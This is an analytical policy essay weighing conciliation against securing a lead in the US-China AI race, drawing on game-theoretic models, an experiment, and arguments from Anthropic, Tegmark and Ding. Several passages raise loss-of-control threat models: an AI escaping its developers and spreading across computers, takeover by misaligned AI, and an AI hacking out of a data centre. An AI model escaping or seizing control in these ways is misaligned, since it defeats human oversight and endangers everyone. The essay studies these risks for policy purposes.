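Lowering enmity helps in every row, but the race is more dangerous when teams know something than when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues thought the case where teams know nothing fitted AI research in 2013, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Labs can now compare their models on public tests, so one of the lower rows probably fits better. In those rows, being open about capabilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42% if enmity is moderate. But openness makes the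 race more dangerous if skill matters much more than risk-taking, so labs can't draw a general rule from the model about how much to reveal.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing, but the firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. Not knowing a rival's capabilities might make firms more careful in a single race, but it makes a lasting agreement harder to maintain.

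More teams usually mean more danger. With five ignorant teams instead of two, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80% at enmity 1, and from zero to 60% at enmity 0.5. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner of a large field is then unlikely to be a weak team that gambled. The added danger is a problem for accommodation that involves supplying chips or techniques to Chinese labs, since that could put more teams within reach of winning.

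The model also gives a reason to want a long lead. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, again up to a maximum of 1. The trailing team can overtake only by being less careful than the leader, and it will do that only if it minds losing enough. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 at enmity 1 and 0.6 at enmity 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but this result depends on the trailing team's enmity. American labs could therefore be more careful if their lead were longer, as Amodei wants, or if Beijing had less to fear from an American victory.

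### How well the model fits real developers

A mathematical model can show that an argument is coherent, but not that people behave as the argument describes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the idea on pairs of volunteers. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

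The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent did. Players also became less careful when they fell behind and more careful when they were ahead, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

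Players responded to what their rival did, which gives some support for reciprocity. But the result also suggests that an American lead would make American labs more careful and Chinese labs less so, so the overall effect is unclear. The players were also individuals rather than companies or governments, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a real loss of control would hurt the careful side too.

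Perhaps the best evidence about actual labs is what their leaders say. Amodei wrote that American labs could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. That is close to the model's result, and Amodei makes these decisions. But a company that wanted tighter controls on its competitors would say the same thing, so his statement isn't conclusive.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that a system has to be safe in at least some respects to work in the real world, so developers have a reason to invest in safety even in a race. This is true of faults that customers notice, such as a coding assistant deleting files. Competition gives a lab much less reason to prevent failures that are rare or that appear only in later, more capable models.

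Supporters of racing also argue that safety research depends on AI progress, because researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI when they have powerful AI to study and to use as an assistant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing leaves less time for this research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if competition keeps a lab from stopping when a model fails one.

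A harder problem for accommodation is that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also racing one another, and a settlement with China would not end that race. But it would remove the usual argument against restraining all three by law, which is that China would not stop.

### The shared interest in keeping control

If an AI system escapes its developers and spreads through the world's computers, it matters little to anyone else which country built it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that no state gains when a rival loses control of a system far more intelligent than people, so every state has a reason to share methods of preventing this. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use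 of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

The physicist Max Tegmark took the argument further in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which attacked the strategy Amodei had called an "entente". Under that strategy, a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, block its adversaries' access to chips, and use the resulting military superiority and economic benefits to win over other countries. Tegmark called this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. Both would lose, he argued, because people are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, than to knowing how to control it.

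Tegmark's alternative was "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular goals. Each country would adopt safety standards for its own benefit, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and would hold back AGI until developers could show with numbers that the risk was acceptably low. China and the United States would then have a reason to harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow. The plan is attractive because it can start without a treaty or any concession, but it works only if both governments judge the danger as Tegmark does. It is also hard to say whether a general-purpose model such as Mythos counts as tool AI or AGI.

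One reader replied to Tegmark that the real disagreement was over whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader guessed that Amodei put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5% to 25%, and the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. These figures are a stranger's guesses, but someone who believed them could accept everything Tegmark says about the danger of racing and still want to race.

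Rendall and colleagues answer in part that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. Tegmark answers that racing is more likely to put a machine in charge than a democracy. Neither answer removes the fear of a Chinese victory, and how much weight that fear deserves depends on how likely loss of control is, which nobody can estimate well. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but they also cite a review of the evidence that concluded it is hard to be very confident either way.

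AI could cause a catastrophe even if it did what its makers intended. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks, one of which is a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend). The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that add up to collapse, and a gradual, unplanned transfer of power to machines. This supports their view that a race would not necessarily end safely even if the winner had solved alignment. It is weaker evidence of a common interest, because the fear that a rival will misuse its AI is what makes each side want to develop advanced AI first.

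### What the winner would win

Much of the pressure to race comes from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would have one. If AI improves through many small steps, being one step ahead may not be enough to dominate, and a country might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15.

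It is also hard to stay that far ahead. A follower can distill the leader's models, as Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing, or steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the fifth level would keep out the best-resourced state hackers. AI companies were generally thought to reach the second or third. A rival that could not catch up might instead sabotage the leader's data centres.

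The obvious reply is that AI could improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months became overwhelming. Amodei thinks the early stages of this self-improvement have begun, so a lab cannot dismiss the idea. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that very rapid self-improvement would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would dominate anyone. They admit that none of their points is conclusive. A fast and lucky winner could still get the advantage they doubt, and a lab would not know in advance whether it would be lucky.

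A country that expects to lose the AI race and believes losing would be terrible might attack before its rival finishes, even if that belief is wrong. Rendall and colleagues think AI would make such fears worse, because AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles or aircraft. If AI seemed likely to reveal the location of submarines and mobile launchers, a government might worry that its nuclear weapons would no longer deter anyone. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

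However, Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a losing country would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. They still think a government might take the risk if it saw the other side's AI improving explosively, and they cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war. A preventive attack therefore seems unlikely now, but the chance would probably grow as the leader's advantage became larger and more obvious.

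This is a problem for anyone who wants a commanding American lead, but it doesn't settle how to respond. Washington could reassure Beijing, deter it from attacking, or try to do both. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a lead would bring safety smoothly, because Beijing would have to accept American terms without fighting, and Washington would have to care enough about safety to use its lead to pursue it.

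### Whether there is a race at all

Some people argue that the two countries are not competing for the same thing. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who spent about 20 years working in China, made this case on *The Myth of the AI Race*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast recorded after the May 2026 summit. He said American policy is based on the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will soon dominate, while China mostly wants AI that is good enough to spread through its industries. He estimated that only one or two Chinese labs think about AGI the way American labs do.

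Graylin's main evidence was that China declined to buy Nvidia's H200 chips when Trump offered them. He thought the H200 was probably twice as good as what Huawei was making, so a country desperate to reach AGI would have taken it. China preferred to keep customers for its own chipmakers. He also pointed out that Chinese regulators had checked more than 700 models before release, which counts against the claim that China will never slow down for safety.

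The H200 decision suggests that Beijing is not in a desperate hurry, but it is also consistent with a government that expects a long race and wants to compete without depending on American suppliers. Graylin himself described a Chinese food delivery company that had trained a model on Huawei chips and come within months of the American frontier. A competitor that close can put pressure on American labs whatever its goals. The Chinese reviews he described cover propaganda as well as safety, so passing one does not show that a model is unlikely to escape control.

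Graylin's view matters even if it is only partly right, because if Beijing has not committed itself to a race, American behaviour could affect whether it does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They argued in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that labs were still publishing many of their best models, none of which looked like an all-out race. Some of that evidence is now out of date, as the distillation dispute and the order of June 2026 both show Washington and American labs guarding models more closely than before.

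### Does hostile language from labs make things worse?

Supporters of accommodation argue that each hostile speech from an American lab helps hawks in both Washington and Beijing, who then take steps that seem to prove the other side's hawks right. This argument extends the security dilemma to cover rhetoric as well as weapons. Its supporters have shown that parts of it are true.

Zuckerberg and the Trump administration have both used talk of a race to oppose restrictions on AI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the way people talk about AI makes its current path look inevitable and essential to American dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." If he is right, the people telling the story are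 more responsible for its effects than if they were just describing what China was doing.

Beijing also appears to notice what AI labs say. Chinese officials and state media publicly rebuked Amodei's September essay within two days. But none of the replies shows that Beijing spent more on AI or relaxed a safety rule because of what a lab had said.

The argument depends on the claim that American rhetoric leads China to race, which its proponents mostly assert without evidence. Tegmark wrote that pursuing an entente "virtually guarantees" that China will do the same, but did not show how he knew. Rendall and colleagues say more cautiously that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers do not independently support each other. The study Falcucci cited does not provide the missing evidence, because it tested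 the public rather than officials.

Beijing seems to respond more to what the United States does than to tone. Graylin said that the day after Washington imposed chip sanctions, friends of his in the Chinese semiconductor industry got calls from the government offering money and customers. The government then required data centres to buy some of their chips from Chinese suppliers. This is one person's account, but it describes a specific change in Chinese policy after the sanctions. A sceptic could conclude that labs should worry about chip controls and ignore tone.

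The best reply is that a lab's language can affect Beijing indirectly. When a lab tells Congress that China is an enemy racing for military dominance, it makes export controls easier to pass, and Beijing then reacts to the controls. Nobody has measured how much labs influence those votes. Still, softer language is worth trying even if it is unlikely to help, because a lab would give up very little by no longer exaggerating and could keep describing specific threats such as model theft.

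### From talking to making concessions

Engagement needs only a modest version of this argument. A lab can want its Chinese rivals to keep control of their systems even if it distrusts them and believes they are racing. It can tell them how a dangerous failure happened and how it fixed the problem. Graylin suggested that the two countries also warn each other about flaws in their banks and power grids, agree on genetic sequences that synthesis machines should not make, and set up hotlines so that neither mistakes a terrorist attack for an act of war. Governments would have to run some of these efforts, but labs could supply much of the expertise.

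The main risk of sharing safety methods is that they can also make a model more useful. A technique that makes an AI agent follow instructions reliably improves safety, but it also helps anyone who wants to sell or weaponise the agent. A lab would have to review each method before sharing it, and hold back some that would have made Chinese systems safer.

Concessions need a stronger argument, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own payoffs show. They start from the view that each country does best by racing whatever the other does, and then revise the numbers in light of their arguments. The table gives the payoff to one country:

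| Argument included so far | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing raises the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The danger of racing does not change the decision by itself. In the second row, a country still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the third, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The last row is the only one where a country does better by holding back when its rival does, and that requires cooperation to work well enough to be worth the extra 2 points. If the rival races anyway, the country that held back still gets the worst result.

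With the last row's numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will do the same. If being left behind by a racing rival is worth -10 rather than 0, as someone who feared permanent Chinese domination might say, the required chance rises to about 85%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to look at the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, so neither figure is an estimate. But the example shows why two people can agree that a race is terrible and still disagree about selling chips to China.

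In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. A concession that shrinks the American lead by a fifth therefore makes the leader more careful only if it reduces Beijing's enmity by more than a fifth. A friendlier tone or a shared safety method barely reduces the lead, so almost any fall in enmity makes the leader more careful. Supplying chips is riskier, because China would keep them even if relations soured again.

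To justify that kind of concession, supporters would need evidence that Beijing would slow down in return, and a way to check that it had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and they are probably right, but a government deciding whether to relax its chip controls still has to judge how likely Beijing is to race anyway.

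## The case for securing a lead first

The main alternative to a conciliatory posture is to secure a lead first. Its supporters also favour talking to Beijing about safety, but they expect the talks to go better once democracies have a large lead in AI, so they want Washington to tighten chip controls now and bargain later. Anthropic has argued for this more fully than any other lab.

### How Anthropic's position developed

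Amodei's argument goes back to "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay mostly about the benefits of AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The essay introduced his phrase for the technology he expected, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at many times human speed. He worried that authoritarian governments would use such a model for repression and favoured an "entente" of democracies to stay ahead of them. Tegmark wrote in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

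In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at a lower cost, and many people took this as proof that chip controls had failed. Amodei answered in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost of a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, and that companies spend the savings on smarter models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would still take millions of chips. If China could get that many, both it and the US would have such AI, and he feared that China would pull ahead by devoting more talent and industry to military uses. If China couldn't, only the US and its allies would have such AI for a while, and they might use it to build even better AI and make their lead last.

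A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped. But he argued that denying those countries chips would give democracies a lead they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. He thought this could work for only a few years, after which China would make its own chips.

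Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, combines these ideas into one argument. It claims that whoever builds the best AI will shape the rules for using it, and that the Chinese Communist Party would use it for repression and military advantage. It also argues that a close race would make labs less careful and governments more reluctant to regulate them. Anthropic thinks computing power decides who leads, since labs need it to train models, serve customers and test new ideas. If Washington stopped chip smuggling, distillation and Chinese use of foreign data centres, democracies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic expects that lead to give the US leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

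Someone who dreads a Chinese lead can still doubt that chip controls would produce a long American lead, or that such a lead would give Washington much leverage. Anthropic says little about how the leverage would work. Amodei was more specific in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, proposing that a coalition of democracies share chips and the benefits of AI with one another and deny chips to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, and ideally the whole world would join. For Beijing, rejecting such repression would mean changing how the party governs, a much bigger concession than testing models for dangerous abilities. An American lead might be enough to get Beijing to agree to testing, but not to change how it governs.

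Shortly after the DeepSeek essay, Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was fairly sceptical of cooperation with China but thought the US should try. He said treaties might make things 10% safer, which would be worth having. He thought two rival powers would agree to stop only if they saw very strong evidence that AI endangered them both. He also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, so the lead-first view is compatible with a good deal of engagement.

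### How large the computing gap is

Anthropic supports its claim about chips with an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The numbers match those in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, where Chris McGuire favoured Huawei by assuming it would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. If Huawei's output doubles but falls from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's, Nvidia's output must grow roughly fourfold in a year, so the 2% figure depends heavily on Nvidia's plans working out.

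Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. It found that Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, even after counting stockpiled and smuggled supplies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Chinese manufacturing. It estimates that Huawei's supplier SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei's Ascend chips if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a die is only the processor inside a finished AI chip, so extra dies won't help much while memory is scarce.

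An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that leading Chinese models optimised for domestic hardware prove that China can build competitive AI systems. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, because the better Chinese chips look, the weaker the case for keeping Nvidia's chips out of China. Chinese chips can also run good models even if China has far fewer chips than the US.

Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's is a poor measure of the gap between the two countries. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and the American chips that Chinese labs smuggle or rent abroad. Anthropic also cites a more relevant figure, that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector under tighter controls. But it attributes this figure to "one study" without naming the study or explaining its assumptions.

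Projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest that the 11-fold figure is plausible. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised them in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). The US would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Smuggled chips would then supply about two thirds of China's new computing power, so better enforcement could make a large difference. Alexander reports that the bureau responsible for enforcement has only about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

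Legal sales could matter even more. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* examined a proposal to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, which already needed an export licence. With the B30A, Chinese labs could build supercomputers as powerful as American ones for about 20% more. According to Alexander, the institute calculated that these sales would shrink the American advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about 2 times. The H200, which Trump approved and China turned down, is an older chip.

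### How far ahead the American models are

The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in chips would suggest. Alexander estimates that ten times as much computing power is worth one to two years. But Hassabis and Mozilla estimate the gap at roughly four to six months, and Anthropic claims only that American models are "at least several months" ahead. Hassabis and Anthropic compete with the Chinese labs, while Mozilla doesn't but promotes open-source software and may like to see open models doing well.

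The real gap could be larger or smaller than these estimates. Mozilla compared closed American models with open-weight ones, but Anthropic says Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models proprietary. Leaving those models out could make China look further behind than it is. American labs also sometimes withhold a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, which could make China look closer than it is.

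The gap doesn't seem to be growing either. In January 2025 Amodei judged that a DeepSeek model was close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. If that is comparable with the later estimates, Chinese labs have caught up slightly while their disadvantage in chips has grown. Anthropic says they keep pace by distilling American models and getting around the export controls. It cites a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia.

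Another possible explanation is that ideas spread quickly, so a lab can copy a result with much less computing power than the first lab needed to find it. If Anthropic's explanation is right, closing the loopholes might lengthen the lead to about the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. If the spread of ideas matters more, even perfect enforcement might add only a few months. Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, so the figure is closer to a target than a forecast.

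### Do export controls slow China down?

Some evidence supports Chan's warning that chip controls push China to develop its own chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports analysts' forecast that Nvidia's share of China's AI processor market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, which they attribute to the US restrictions and to pressure for Chinese suppliers to meet most of the demand. Huawei's new 950PR chip performs somewhere between Nvidia's H100 and H200, and Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking many of them together.

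But market share does not measure China's computing power. When Nvidia leaves the market, Huawei can win its customers even if they end up with fewer or worse chips than before.

Anthropic points out that Beijing launched major programmes to develop its chip industry, such as Made in China 2025, years before the controls. Alexander thinks China would use American chips and keep developing its own, because its leaders have long wanted to avoid depending on foreigners. Beijing's refusal of the H200 fits his view, although it may also reflect a lesson China learned from the controls. Graylin's story about officials calling chip companies the day after the sanctions suggests that the controls at least made an existing policy more urgent.

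Executives at top Chinese labs say a shortage of computing power is holding them back, and they blame the controls. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said supplying American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. These executives would benefit from looser controls, so they have a reason to exaggerate. But Anthropic says that the people in China who call the controls futile are mainly officials and state media, and an executive who contradicts them is probably not doing so for convenience.

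Some people also worry that a chip shortage makes Chinese researchers more efficient. Alexander replies that Chinese models don't need less computing power than American ones. He also notes that people who make this argument never propose imposing strict safety rules on American labs to make them more inventive.

Export controls on chips probably slow Chinese AI for now. It is much harder to tell whether they hasten the day when China no longer needs American chips, because nobody can observe what Huawei would have done without them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he thought this was almost irrelevant because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. He has since written that he would oppose selling chips to China even if powerful AI were much further away, since China will develop its own industry either way.

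### The lead as a budget for slowing down

An advocate of caution might want a long lead because it would let American labs slow down without Beijing's agreement. Amodei gave ChinaTalk the example of a country with a two-year lead, which could spend six months making its AI safe and still be 18 months ahead.

The calculation is simple subtraction. Suppose the US is six months ahead and wants to keep a reserve of two months. If China doesn't slow down, American labs can stop for four months before they reach the reserve. With a lead of 18 months they can stop for 16. If China works at half its usual pace, the lead shrinks by only half a month for every month the Americans stop, so they can stop for twice as long:

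| American lead | China keeps its usual pace | China works at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 18 months | 16 months | 32 months |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show why the lead-first view appeals to people who care about safety. A long lead with no help from China allows more delay than a short lead with a lot of help. An agreement is also more useful when the lead is longer, since getting China to halve its pace adds 4 months of delay in the first row and 16 in the second.

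The amount of delay a lead allows is less certain than the table suggests. Estimates of the lead are rough, and if labs believe they are six months ahead when they are only four, a four-month delay uses up the whole lead. Delays also leave less room for later ones. After a 16-month delay, the US would be two months ahead and unable to delay again when the next dangerous model arrived, unless chip controls were still widening the gap. But a rival that relies on copying American models would have nothing new to copy during a pause, so it might catch up more slowly than the table assumes.

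The lead also belongs to the country, so no single lab can use it to slow down. If Anthropic stopped for four months, OpenAI and Google would pass it long before DeepSeek did. Amodei responds that governments can put every company in the democracies under the same law, but cannot do this with China.

### What safety measures cost

Many safety measures would use little of this budget. Alexander looked at bills that require the largest labs to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test models for abilities such as designing biological weapons. He guessed that the testing would cost a lab about $25 million, while training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delays would bring the full cost to about 1% of the cost of training. He allowed another 1% for measures he expected campaigners to ask for next, such as outside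 audits and checks on where chips are.

If training costs rise by 2%, an American lab that could have trained a model 10 times bigger than China's best can train one about 9.8 times bigger. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. If equal percentage changes are worth equal amounts of time, the 2% increase would shorten the lead by about three to six days, while chip sales that cut the advantage from tenfold to twofold would shorten it by 8 to 17 months. Alexander therefore objects to people such as David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, who opposed safety rules because of the race with China while working to loosen chip controls.

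Some safety rules could even protect the lead. Alexander notes that measures to stop an AI from hacking its way out of a data centre also make it harder for Chinese spies to hack in, and that tracking chips' locations would make them much harder to smuggle.

His estimate doesn't include the time lost when a lab stops because a model failed a test, which can be substantial. Amodei proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. If each wait delayed the successor by the same amount, a four-month budget would be used up in one or two generations. A longer lead therefore does little to help labs run tests, but it gives them much more time to act on bad results.

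### Ding's objections

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacked the assumptions behind the 2028 paper, starting with its timeline. In January 2025 Amodei thought transformative AI would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper's forecast is that it will arrive by 2028. Ding said he had been hearing since 2017 that AGI was two years away. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, chip controls look worse, because China has time to develop its own chips and build supply chains that the US cannot block.

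A record of premature predictions is a good reason to distrust the next one, but a delay of a year or so is weak evidence for a delay of ten. One reader complained that Ding gave only one sentence to the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Ding's evidence on that point was an OpenAI team of three engineers who built software without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. Ding reasoned that an army or a whole economy would take much longer to adjust.

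Ding argues more broadly that inventing a technology is much quicker than putting it to use. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding found that electricity took decades to change armed forces, and that it mainly affected communications, transport and logistics rather than producing new weapons. That history is probably a better guide to drones and factories than to hacking, where a user can benefit from a model almost immediately. With access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The case for urgency is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for most other military uses.

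Anthropic also fears that China will adopt AI faster than the US, even if Chinese models are slightly worse. Alexander agrees that China's strength is in applications, especially manufacturing. Ding disagrees, and points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Whoever is right, having the best model is only part of what makes a country powerful, and an extra year's lead in models may provide less security than Anthropic expects.

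Ding thinks the choice between two futures is false. He doubts that China keeping pace in AI would entrench authoritarian rule worldwide, and compares that claim to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy. *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, in 404 Media, similarly objects that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only choices. Anthropic's scenarios also leave out the future that supporters of accommodation want, in which the two countries stay close in AI capability and still agree on limits.

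Ding argues that tighter chip controls will undermine the safety talks Anthropic says it wants. He thinks this will matter most if governments come to rely on checks built into chips, presumably because the US could not build them into chips that China makes. He concedes that the controls might be justified anyway, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge the harm to the talks.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead would be safer, and quotes Armstrong and colleagues in support. But the passage he quotes is about the number of teams in a race, not the distance between them. In their model, when every team's capabilities are public, a longer lead makes the leader more careful.

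A lab can accept only part of Anthropic's position. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks that framing the situation so aggressively as a contest with an adversary will not lead to good results. A lab could follow his advice by defending the controls as a way to gain time and leaving out the language about China's government.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

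The budget argument works only if the leading country is willing to slow down. Anthropic's own good scenario for 2028 gives little reason to expect that. In that scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, which means American labs are probably not slowing down much. The US uses its position to export AI, strengthen its cyber defences and shape international rules, but Anthropic doesn't describe anyone delaying a model.

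The US is already a few months ahead, and its government refuses to slow down. Bessent justified this by saying China won't pause, which would be a weaker excuse if China were 18 months behind. But Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" is a reason to keep racing however long the lead is. Amodei has written that, with trillions of dollars a year at stake, even the simplest safety measures struggle to become law. Much of the commercial pressure comes from competition among American companies, and wouldn't ease if Chinese companies fell further behind.

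A longer lead would still help the supporters of regulation. Amodei told ChinaTalk that opponents of American safety laws were "absolutely correct" to argue that China would jump ahead if the US slowed itself down, and he saw a wide lead over China as the solution. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players took fewer risks when they were ahead, though the evidence for this was weak. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model shows that a lab can accept some delay without a law or treaty requiring it.

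Six weeks is far less than 16 months, though, and no company is likely to give up that much time while its American rivals continue. In June 2026 Amodei proposed requiring outside testing of the most powerful models and letting the government block the release of unsafe ones. If Congress tightened chip controls without passing such a law, it would lengthen the American lead and leave each lab free to use the extra time to get further ahead.

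### How much worse a Chinese lead would be

The value of a lead also depends on the harm it would prevent. Amodei mainly fears that AI will remove a limit on tyranny. Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, whereas armed drones would not. A system that read everyone's messages could also list everybody who disagreed with the government. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a large scale.

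Amodei also fears conquest. In his June essay he wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter a country with far better AI, because it might find its enemy's submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. He accepts that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

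China could use AI for repression at home without being ahead. Even in Anthropic's good scenario, China matches 2028's best American models in 2029 or 2030. Chip controls would therefore delay the most advanced automated repression by a year or two, but would not prevent it. Amodei acknowledges that even if no country could overpower the others, each could still use AI to control its own people.

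Conquest would require a very large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world, and their reasons apply to China as much as to America, so a Chinese lead of a few months would probably not be enough.

But even a short lead could matter in hacking. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Ding sees some truth in this, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a lab to share what it found with the government. However, he says it is unclear whom the rules cover, and he isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

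An American lead has its own dangers. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies like his. Democracies have courts and elections to prevent this, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards.

A Chinese lead would probably be worse than an American one, since China already runs a high-tech surveillance state and its citizens can't vote the Communist Party out. That is a strong reason for the US not to fall behind, but it doesn't show that the US needs a lead of one or two years. The extra time would be valuable mainly for safety work, and American labs would have to be willing, or legally required, to use it for that.

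## Would Beijing negotiate, and would it keep a deal?

Some people object that conciliation is naive because Beijing will not negotiate in earnest or will not comply with what it signs. They can mean quite different things by this.

Some skeptics think Beijing won't talk at all. The Pentagon had reason to think so in May 2023, when it complained that China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for talks between senior defence leaders since 2021. Others expect Beijing to talk but concede nothing important. Bessent made a similar claim when he said the US could not pause because the Chinese wouldn't, although he also leads the American side in the AI talks. Still others, including Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, expect Beijing to cheat. Rubio told the Senate in January 2025 that China had lied, cheated, hacked and stolen its way to superpower status.

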